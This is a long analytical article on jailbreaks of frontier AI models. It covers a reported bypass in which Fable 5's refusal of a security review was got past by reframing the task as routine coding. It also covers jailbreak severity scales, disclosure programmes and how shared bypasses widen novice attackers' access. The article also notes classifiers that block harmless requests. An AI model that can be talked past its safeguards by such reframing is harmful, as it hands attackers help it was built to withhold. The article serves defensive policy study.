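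Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first scheme for rewarding people who report flaws, gave a similar account after reviewing parts of the report. According to her description, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then presented the task as routine programming work and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Willison agreed with Moussouris that it was absurd to treat this as a dangerous jailbreak, since people use coding models to fix bugs.

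This evidence is fairly convincing about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but less so about what someone else could have obtained with the same method. Known and planted flaws are easier to find than unknown ones, so weaker models should do well on them. A better test would have used the bypass to look for difficult, undiscovered flaws and compared Fable 5's results with those of the other models. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a test.

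Anthropic's rules also make the exploit demonstration harder to dismiss. In a later explanation of Fable 5's safeguards, the company classifies finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk and says it blocks this only out of caution. It classifies developing exploits as high-risk and says it intends to block it. Yet it described everything in the Amazon report as routine defensive work. The two statements are compatible if a script that checks a patch counts as defence, although the same script may also work against an unpatched computer.

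The government treated OpenAI more mildly a few weeks later. It had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but then let the company release GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the rules for reporting security flaws, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in that model within hours. That finding appears more serious than Amazon's. Officials may have had unpublished information about either case, or they may have become used to jailbreaks by July.

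### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

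The 99% figure covers only one technique, and the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more. Fable 5 was already cautious, because the company had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that somebody who gets slightly past them reaches only harmless material. The classifier stopped one innocent request, for recent literature on jailbreaks, during the research for Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

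When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The repair may therefore have done little to reduce what a user could obtain, although it addressed the government's complaint about Fable 5.

Officials had apparently told Anthropic to block every jailbreak, according to a WIRED report that Park (2026) relays in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*. In the same month Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at another Commerce Department agency, NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how hard a successful prompt is to find or how much harm it would allow, and officials needed to know both in June. They eventually accepted an imperfect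 repair, but published no standard that the next company could use to predict when they would step in.

### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

CNAS proposed such a standard on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate them on four axes:

- Universality is the range of requests that the jailbreak unlocks, from a single prompt to several unrelated subjects.
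- Depth is how long it keeps working, from one question and answer to a long task that the model carries out by itself.
- Unlocks means how dangerous the resulting answers or actions are, compared with what people can already get.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

The diffusion axis starts with a single sophisticated team and moves on to moderately capable groups that share methods. CNAS also distinguishes between publicly describing a technique and posting a prompt that uses it. Someone who reads the description still has to write a working prompt, whereas anyone can copy a posted one. Few ratings of security flaws make this distinction so plainly.

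CNAS gives no points or weights. The government would match its response to the overall risk, from a repair to requiring identity checks or withdrawing the model. It could also help likely victims protect themselves, which would be useful if a jailbreak had already spread too far to contain.

Anthropic outlined its own scheme on 30 June and later published a draft. It is developing the scheme, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of four scores.

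The first score, capability gain, measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. A jailbreak gets the maximum of 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the output either matches an expert's or greatly speeds up experts. It scores lower if an expert has to pick the useful answers out of many bad ones. Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for, and a technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.

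Ease of weaponization measures the effort and skill that someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic ties ease of weaponization to skill with chatbots, which is close to using skill, and capability gain to skill in hacking, which is domain skill. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It gets full marks if the technique is public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and 0 if a trusted person keeps the technique confidential or if finding it takes months of specialist work.

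The total sets a minimum level, which the raters can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, if no quick repair exists, or if somebody could combine it with another open jailbreak. But if capability gain is 0, the rating stops at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

### The same jailbreak before and after it spreads

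In an invented example, a jailbreak lets a model find flaws in several kinds of web software that weaker models usually miss. A practised chatbot user can get it to work in two or three tries, even during a long task. At first only the developer and the tester who found it know about it, but then somebody posts the prompt on a public forum. The scores below are also invented, based on the assumption that all four of Anthropic's axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

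| Axis | Held privately | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic: breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic: ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic: discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| **Anthropic: total** | **7** | **11** |
| CNAS: universality | Many requests in one field | Many requests in one field |
| CNAS: depth | Long tasks | Long tasks |
| CNAS: unlocks | Moderate | Moderate |
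| CNAS: diffusion | One skilled tester | Prompt anyone can copy |

The total rises by more than half even though the model and the prompt are the same in both columns. Ease of weaponization stays at 3 because Anthropic scores it on the assumption that the attacker already has the technique. This score would also rise if somebody built the prompt into a program that carried out the remaining steps. The four extra points raise the final level by one step or more, depending on where Anthropic draws the boundaries, and even one step is supposed to mean a jailbreak several times as serious.

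The lower rating makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it could make a developer too relaxed. Somebody can post a prompt in a minute, while a new classifier takes time to train and test. The rating is also only valid if no one else has found the same jailbreak. ENISA's smartcard evaluators avoid this problem by assuming full sharing from the start. A developer could calculate both totals as soon as a report arrives and use the higher one to decide how quickly to prepare a repair.

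Raters also have to know how far a jailbreak has spread. This is easy to find out if the jailbreak is on Reddit, but much harder if a group teaches it face to face, as Boko Haram's trainers did. A company could give a low score to a jailbreak known only within such a group, even while hundreds of fighters benefit from it.

### What counts as a gain

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would probably score 0 for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same. It would therefore be rated CJS-0, even though it led to Anthropic's best public model going offline for 19 days. Anthropic designed this measure after the dispute, and it supports the company's side, since it may make the order of 12 June look like an overreaction.

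Discoverability is less clear in this case. The fact that few people knew of the bypass suggests a low score. But if Moussouris describes it correctly, an ordinary programmer might have found it by accident, and Anthropic's rule gives the maximum score to a technique that easy to find. A bypass that almost nobody knows about when it is reported can still spread very easily.

A jailbreak's capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today is rated CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects it.

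That is fair for an old flaw with a well-known repair, but less comforting when the other "tool" is a rival's model. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what people can get from the others. Open-weight models make this more likely, since they reach similar abilities within months. The score measures what one jailbreak adds, which is useful to the company that has to repair it, but governments also need to know how much harm all the available models allow together.

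Another problem is that the scale gives most weight to help for experts. A jailbreak that brings a beginner up to the level of a mediocre hacker gets a lower capability score than one that speeds up a professional. This seems right for any single user, but the total harm could be larger if ten thousand beginners use the first jailbreak, and discoverability is the only part of the score that reflects how many people use a jailbreak.

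Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its scale. CVSS has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades and gave companies and governments a common language. But many used the score alone to decide what to repair, which some research found no better than choosing flaws at random. The US government recently dropped CVSS as the basis of its repair deadlines. A newer system estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. No one yet has an equivalent for jailbreaks, but the forums and chat channels where people share them would be an obvious source of data.

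The article also points out that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. Its author doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer to see the work move to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The author is a founding member of that project and admits the bias, but Anthropic can hardly be a neutral judge of jailbreaks in Claude.

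Anthropic still called its scale an early draft in late November, and it does not appear to have published a revision since July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other developers to join the work and extend it to subjects such as biological weapons.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A jailbreak can stay private long enough to be fixed only if its finder has a reason to report it. Companies only recently began paying for such reports through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. When Anthropic began testing an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, no technology company had a formal way to pay independent researchers for safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In a later round, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system that could help with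 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Developers have often ignored or turned away people outside such schemes who report jailbreaks. Michael Fire and Lior Rokach told several leading developers about a universal jailbreak, and Futurism reports that some never answered, while others replied that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounties. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report a jailbreak, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. People who find jailbreaks may also fear punishment, since deliberately seeking harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules.

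Anthropic and OpenAI require participants in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to accept secrecy agreements. Anthropic's forbids them to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after the jailbreak has been fixed. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that neither agreement has a time limit, and that a participant may not be free to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Another model could well share the weakness, since prompts written for ChatGPT have often worked on other chatbots.

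Software security has an older compromise called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits, usually a few months, while the maker prepares a fix, and then may publish. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of flaws to the companies affected, sometimes several at once, and arranged when everyone will go public.

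The companies have a good reason for some secrecy, because a jailbreak published before a repair is ready can help anyone who reads about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let secrecy agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers. But they want people who find jailbreaks to be free to tell governments and other affected companies and, after a repair or a set waiting period, to describe the work in general terms. Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its chatbot, but these offer no way to describe a method and no promise of a reply.

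The critics also suspect that companies ignore reports to avoid legal liability. Legal scholars have warned that a company which records a danger in its product may help future plaintiffs prove negligence, so it could be safer for the company not to acknowledge a report. This motive is plausible, but no one has shown that it explains any particular silence, which could also be due to a shortage of staff to answer reports.

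After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic set up a programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. It is more open than the company's weapons bounty. Anyone can join without signing a secrecy agreement, and participants can tell other affected companies what they find and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to government pressure, and the timing supports them. The subject may also have played a part, because software makers can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, while nobody can withdraw accurate instructions for a biological weapon.

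Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a jailbreak has been fixed. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, a researcher who worked with CERT staff reported two jailbreaks of Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock-market flotation, the researcher retried one with the same prompts and found it still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not respond. This is one person's account, reported second-hand, but a participant in Anthropic's weapons bounty who found the same thing would have needed the company's permission to tell anyone.

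Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to handle jailbreak reports as CERT/CC handles reports of software flaws. It would grade each report, notify every affected company and the government at the same time, and publish figures on how long repairs took. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and four other universities took a step towards this in July by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool will help only if AI companies choose to respond. Rewording can also revive a blocked jailbreak, so publishing one after the usual wait of a few months could still give readers most of a working method.

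Secrecy agreements stop a jailbreak from spreading if the finder signs, but they can increase its spread if the finder refuses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of signing. Nobody has counted how many finders sign and how many publish, so it is unknown whether the agreements reduce spread overall.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Some people who find a jailbreak keep it to themselves without signing anything. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for posting prompts publicly, had already claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it.

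If the claim was true, the decision kept a powerful bypass away from everyone who would have copied it, without a bounty or a contract. Under Anthropic's scale, a universal jailbreak would score highly for breadth, while one that a trusted finder kept confidential would get 0 for discoverability. But Anthropic would have to decide whether to trust an anonymous person with no obligation to it, and Pliny could publish at any time. Other jailbreakers also learned from the announcement that a universal jailbreak might exist, which could encourage them to look for one.

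Withholding the prompt also kept outsiders from testing it. By early December there seemed to be no public record of a fix, a leak or an independent confirmation. The jailbreak may have stopped working after a routine update, it may still work, or it may never have been as universal as Pliny believed.

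## What spread does to threat models that assume unskilled attackers

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who will attack and with what skill, resources and aims. When AI companies plan for attacks with biological and chemical weapons, they usually assume an attacker with little training. A few experts could already do great harm without a chatbot, so the main worry is that a model might let many more people do the same.

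### Thresholds written around novices

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without matching safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, repeats this threshold almost word for word.

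Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the equivalent threshold at significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help such people develop weapons. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the people of concern are "low to medium resourced actors", which describes their money and staff more than their training. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), a Google DeepMind executive said in July that the company's models had not yet reached its critical threshold.

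*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI's definition does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. For a million people with a basic technical background, 0.01% is 100 people.

The companies do not assume unskilled attackers in all their threat models. OpenAI defines its middle tier for hacking as substantial help to small organisations, without mentioning novices. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, for which it imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

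### What the word "novice" leaves out

A biology novice who has never grown cells in a laboratory could still get past a chatbot's safeguards, because they could be an expert jailbreaker or could paste in a prompt written by one. People can easily make the mistake of assuming that someone without domain skill can't bypass safeguards.

Google makes a similar inference about theft in its framework. It reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model, and it recommends a moderate level of security partly for that reason. This is sensible for direct theft, since breaking into Google takes skill, but if a more capable group stole the model and published it, people with few resources could download it. The inference would be much weaker for jailbreaks, which people share all the time.

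Anthropic's threat model accounts for this spread. In its February 2026 risk report, the company thinks the most likely version of the threat is someone using a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to get lasting help with a weapon. It adds that many such jailbreaks exist for most AI models, at least those without classifiers like its own. Its policy therefore recommends safeguards that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent".

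The mistake is therefore more likely in testing than in the wording of the policies. A company could give novices a protected chatbot, watch them fail to get past its refusals and conclude that novices are harmless. That test would show only what novices could do without help, and sharing gives them access to bypasses that other people found.

### An invented example

A small formula shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose that *N* people want a kind of help that a chatbot refuses to give. A share *s* of them can find a bypass themselves. The bypass reaches a share *r* of the others, and *u* is the fraction of the time that a shared bypass works. Then:

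People with access = *N* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r* × *u*)

The first term counts the finders, who always have access in this example. The second term counts everyone else who has received a shared bypass that works at that moment.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one in a thousand people can find a bypass. In a group of 10,000, 10 people then have access without sharing. If a shared bypass reaches 30% of the rest and works three days in every 30, about 300 more people have access on average, for a total of about 310.

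| Situation | People with access |
|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 10 |
| Shared bypass works three days in 30 | 310 |
| The same, but finding a bypass is ten times harder | 301 |
| The same as the second row, but with half the reach | 160 |
| Shared bypass works one day in 30 | 110 |
| Shared bypass always works | About 3,000 |

Making a bypass ten times harder to find barely changes the total, because nearly everyone with access got it from somebody else. The added difficulty would help much more if it left long periods when nobody had a working bypass to share, which the formula would represent as a lower *u*. Faster repairs have a large effect for the same reason. The last row resembles an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, which keeps working for anyone who has downloaded it.

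The formula treats *r* and *u* as independent, but they probably are not. A jailbreak that reaches many people is also easier for the company to notice and fix, which is why some Discord users kept theirs private. The formula also treats access as all or nothing, but some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The finder does not have to be one of the 10,000, since hobbyists publish jailbreaks too.

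Threat models that assume unskilled attackers also leave out people who need no bypass. Anthropic lets some vetted users work without its biological classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months when Anthropic's contractors also faced no such filters.

### Access for a day and access for months

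The total of 310 is the number of people with access on a typical day. Over several months, nearly all of the roughly 3,000 people the bypass reached would have access at some point. Whether that is dangerous depends on how long they need access.

Suppose a project requires a chatbot's help on 30 separate days. If bypasses worked one day in 10, the project would take about 300 days, even if the user received every new bypass immediately. If they worked one day in 30, it would take about 900 days, and many people would give up. A user with an altered model on their own computer could finish in a month.

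Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work across many questions without degrading the answers, and less about those that work only briefly. The company concedes that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It thinks this is much less likely to succeed, but does not claim to be confident of this.

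The argument is stronger for biology than for some other kinds of misuse. Someone who wants a fake news story or one working piece of malware may need access for only a few minutes, and they will still have the answer after the company fixes the jailbreak.

### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

The invented example needs better numbers before anyone could use it to decide whether to release a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might get them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a set limit.

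Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project. Paid testers then try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work. Answers receive a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards.

Testers may take the requests in any order, which makes their job easier than a real attacker's. When the developer would have banned a tester for suspicious behaviour, it tells them so and adds time to their record instead. A separate group of testers works out how long a banned user would need to get a new account. This produces a curve, *E*(*n*), for the time someone must spend evading safeguards to get *n* useful answers.

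The next step is to estimate how many attackers would be willing to spend that much time. Experts supply the number of attempts expected in a year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), and the chance of success after time *t* with an unprotected model. They also estimate how long different attackers would persist, written as a probability distribution *f*(*t*). The expected harm per year is:

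Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral averages it over attackers who give up at different times. To find the chance of success with the protected model, Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers ask the same questions in the same order but lose time on safeguards:

*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*n*/*Q* + *E*(*n*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*n*/*Q*)

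*Q* is the number of requests an attacker would make each day without safeguards. An attacker using the model with safeguards reaches the same chance of success, but later. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist if it had never released the model, which leaves the model's uplift, the amount it adds to what people could already do.

In another invented example, an attacker makes two requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 200 requests, or 100 days. Testers find that getting those 200 answers past the safeguards takes another 150 days, so the attacker needs 250 days to reach the same 10%. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and a quarter of attackers would persist for 100 days but only 2% for 250. Counting only those who persist long enough, the expected number of successes falls from 0.25 a year to 0.02, or from one every four years to one every fifty.

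A shared universal jailbreak would undo nearly all of this. The 150 days measure the work of finding ways past the safeguards, and a person who copies someone else's jailbreak skips that work. The attacker is no more skilled in biology, but the project again takes 100 days.

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. Their safety case relies partly on the testers being better at jailbreaking than the average novice attacker. That comparison is not enough by itself, because a novice can copy a jailbreak that may have been found by someone more skilled than any tester. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the testers use anything a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks posted online or sold on black markets. The estimate then depends on how well the testers search for existing jailbreaks as well as how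 well they find their own.

### When a bypass appears after release

Once a model is released, millions of users can look for weaknesses, whereas before release only the testers recruited by the developer could. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its testers working, updates its risk estimate and promises to act within a month if the estimate is heading above the limit. It might repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

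To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many releases in which attackers start their projects at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster pace of someone with an unprotected model. In the example run, risk rose quickly but took three months to cross the limit, because long projects take time even with an unprotected model. A developer that acted within one month would have two months to spare.

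The simulation pessimistically sets both the jailbreak's reach and the fraction of time it works to 1 in the earlier formula. Real jailbreaks usually reach fewer people and stop working sooner, especially if the developer retrains its classifiers every day on the jailbreaks it has found, as in the example. A novice who benefits from only a few answers a day might get only those few before the next update.

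Other assumptions are more optimistic. One is that the number of attempts stays the same after the jailbreak appears. News of it might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried, in which case risk would cross the limit sooner. The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem, and noticing could take far longer if a group teaches the jailbreak in private, as Boko Haram's trainers did. The final option, restricting access, is available only if the developer still controls the model.

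The three months come from example settings and are not a measured safety margin. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn that a month would be far too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem. The model is mainly useful for showing which quantities matter. A company cannot tell how much safer its users are just from the number of hours its testers needed. It also needs to know how long attackers would persist and whether they would have to repeat the testers' work.

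### Most attackers reuse old tools

Research on ordinary hacking suggests that most attackers do not repeat the work of developing an attack. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied attacks that Symantec's security software detected on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. They paired successive attacks on the same machine and checked whether the second exploited the same flaw as the first.

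The later attack usually exploited the same flaw as the earlier one, and became more likely to exploit a new flaw only after about 800 days. The 2015 version of the research, by Allodi and Massacci, similarly found that an exploit lasted two years before attackers replaced it. Earlier work by two of the three researchers had found that attackers used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws listed in public databases.

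Allodi and colleagues explain this with the same work-averse attacker as in the 2015 model. Building an exploit costs a lot at the start, while continuing to use one costs almost nothing. If *N* machines exist and a fraction *θ* of them have the flaw, the number still vulnerable after time *t* is:

*Nθe*<sup>−*λt*</sup>

where *λ* is the rate at which owners install repairs. The attacker keeps the old exploit until so few vulnerable machines remain that building a new one pays. A costly new exploit lengthens the wait, and one that opens many additional machines shortens it. Most of these attackers do not build anything themselves, and instead take their tools from a shared pool, often by buying them.

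This supports the view that attackers' lack of skill gives defenders little protection. The typical mass attacker has little skill at finding flaws and does not need any, because a small supply of shared tools is enough. Yet the same study is evidence against assuming that attackers will exploit every weakness they could. Security planners often make that assumption, which leads them to treat thousands of flaws as urgent when attackers will ignore nearly all of them.

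How far this applies to chatbots depends on how quickly flaws are fixed. Old software exploits remain useful because many owners are slow to update. One study that Allodi and colleagues cite found that fixing 90% of vulnerable machines can take more than six months. Jailbreaks of a centrally run chatbot stop being useful much sooner, so altered open-weight models are a closer match to old exploits.

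The data are also old, dating from July 2013. They record only attacks that Symantec recognised, and they describe people who attack large numbers of similar computers. Specialised groups that choose a particular victim behave differently, and so might a terrorist who needs to succeed only once. Cheap AI help could change even the mass attackers' behaviour. In the model, an attacker whose cost of building exploits falls to zero can deploy a new one at any time, much like the all-powerful attacker security planners fear. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI's researchers got from an open-weight model suggest that this cost is already falling.

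### What novices achieved with unrestricted AI

Shared bypasses may give many novices unrestricted access to a model. Researchers can test what novices could do with that access by giving them a model with its safeguards switched off, to simulate a perfect jailbreak, and comparing them with people who have only the internet.

Anthropic ran such a trial on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic, participants with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those without it. The ratio, 2.53, was slightly below the 2.8 threshold the company had set for stronger safeguards, but it applied them anyway. Every plan still contained critical failures, so even the higher-scoring ones were not workable.

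Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices a choice of leading models for computer-based tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory problems. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using AI and not using it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

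The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. But they also say the largest improvement on any one test was roughly fourfold, which is hard to reconcile with a higher overall average. The 4.16 may be a ratio of odds, in which case a rise from 10% to 32% correct would produce it. Either way, the gain is large. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

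Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This is direct evidence that people who know little biology can get past a chatbot's protections. However, some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, and the models dated from the first half of 2025. It may also be that the models would have answered many of the questions without a bypass.

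### The same help in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields, so they fit the companies' definition of a novice well.

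The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions. They had to work out how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic code. Participants also had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

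Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI had no measurable benefit in the trial, but nine successes in total are too few to rule out a moderate one. The statistical range for AI's effect runs from cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The partial results look better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

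The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and beginners had trouble noticing the errors. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows what to do with one's hands. By the last week, people with AI thought it had helped them less than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

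Hong and colleagues' trial is good evidence that domain skill still mattered in mid-2025, because everyone in the AI group already had the access that a bypass would provide. The forum study similarly found that beginners got little from jailbroken chatbots. But the models are now well over a year old, and in both trials of early models, users failed to get the best out of them. In the computer-based trial, the models often did better alone than when a novice directed them. A newer model that directs the work, checks photographs of it and catches its own mistakes could produce a different result.

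### How the two barriers combine

People who argue that shared bypasses make it unsafe to assume attackers are unskilled are mostly right about access, because anyone may be able to copy a jailbreak and most attackers have long preferred copying. Once attackers have access, the evidence better supports those who argue that a lack of domain skill still holds most people back, at least for laboratory work. The two positions conflict only if one of them is treated as enough to determine how dangerous a model is.

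The laboratory trial gives a rough way to combine them. In its statistical model, people with AI were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, though this estimate is very uncertain. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, that would mean about two more successes for every 100 people with access. If only the 10 finders in the invented example had access, we would expect 0.2 additional successes. With 310 people, we would expect between six and seven, and with 3,000, more than 60.

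These are successes at a training exercise in a laboratory that somebody else paid for, so they can't be used to estimate the number of weapons. The true effect may also be zero, since slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. But the calculation shows why spread matters even if AI helps each person only a little. If access grows 31-fold, so does the expected number of people AI helps succeed, provided that those who copy a bypass benefit as much as those who find one. Those who copy may benefit less if people who can find a bypass tend to be more capable generally.

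Domain skill is also a stronger barrier in some subjects than in others. A biologist has to handle cells and equipment, while a software agent can carry out much of a computer attack by itself. OpenAI reserves its highest hacking tier for models that can plan and execute new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Someone using such a model would need little domain skill, so the model's safeguards would matter much more.

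A cautious threat model would therefore assume that a novice has the best jailbreak in circulation, unless there is evidence that sharing has failed. It would also need new trials as models improve, because the laboratory result applies to mid-2025 models and novices may perform better with more capable ones.

Groups such as Boko Haram's AI units can also pool jailbreaking and domain skills, so a trial of novices working alone would underestimate them.

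### Attackers who already have the training

Some people who misuse AI are not novices. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the people involved as scientific researchers. Some of the evidence does not fully support that headline. Anthropic says, in an account carried by the American radio station WDBO, that some of the research could lead to better vaccines but could also make a pathogen more dangerous.

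Anthropic said that its older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it had aimed their safeguards mostly at information that might help novices recreate known threats. That was a reasonable choice for those models, but it means a trained scientist's questions might not have triggered the safeguards.

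As models become useful to experts, a shared bypass could matter more to them than to beginners. A novice who copies a jailbreak still has to learn laboratory work, while a trained biologist who is bad at jailbreaking may lack only the prompt. Far fewer people have that training, but nothing in the laboratory trial suggests that they would fail at the same steps as novices.

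## Which measures have slowed spread

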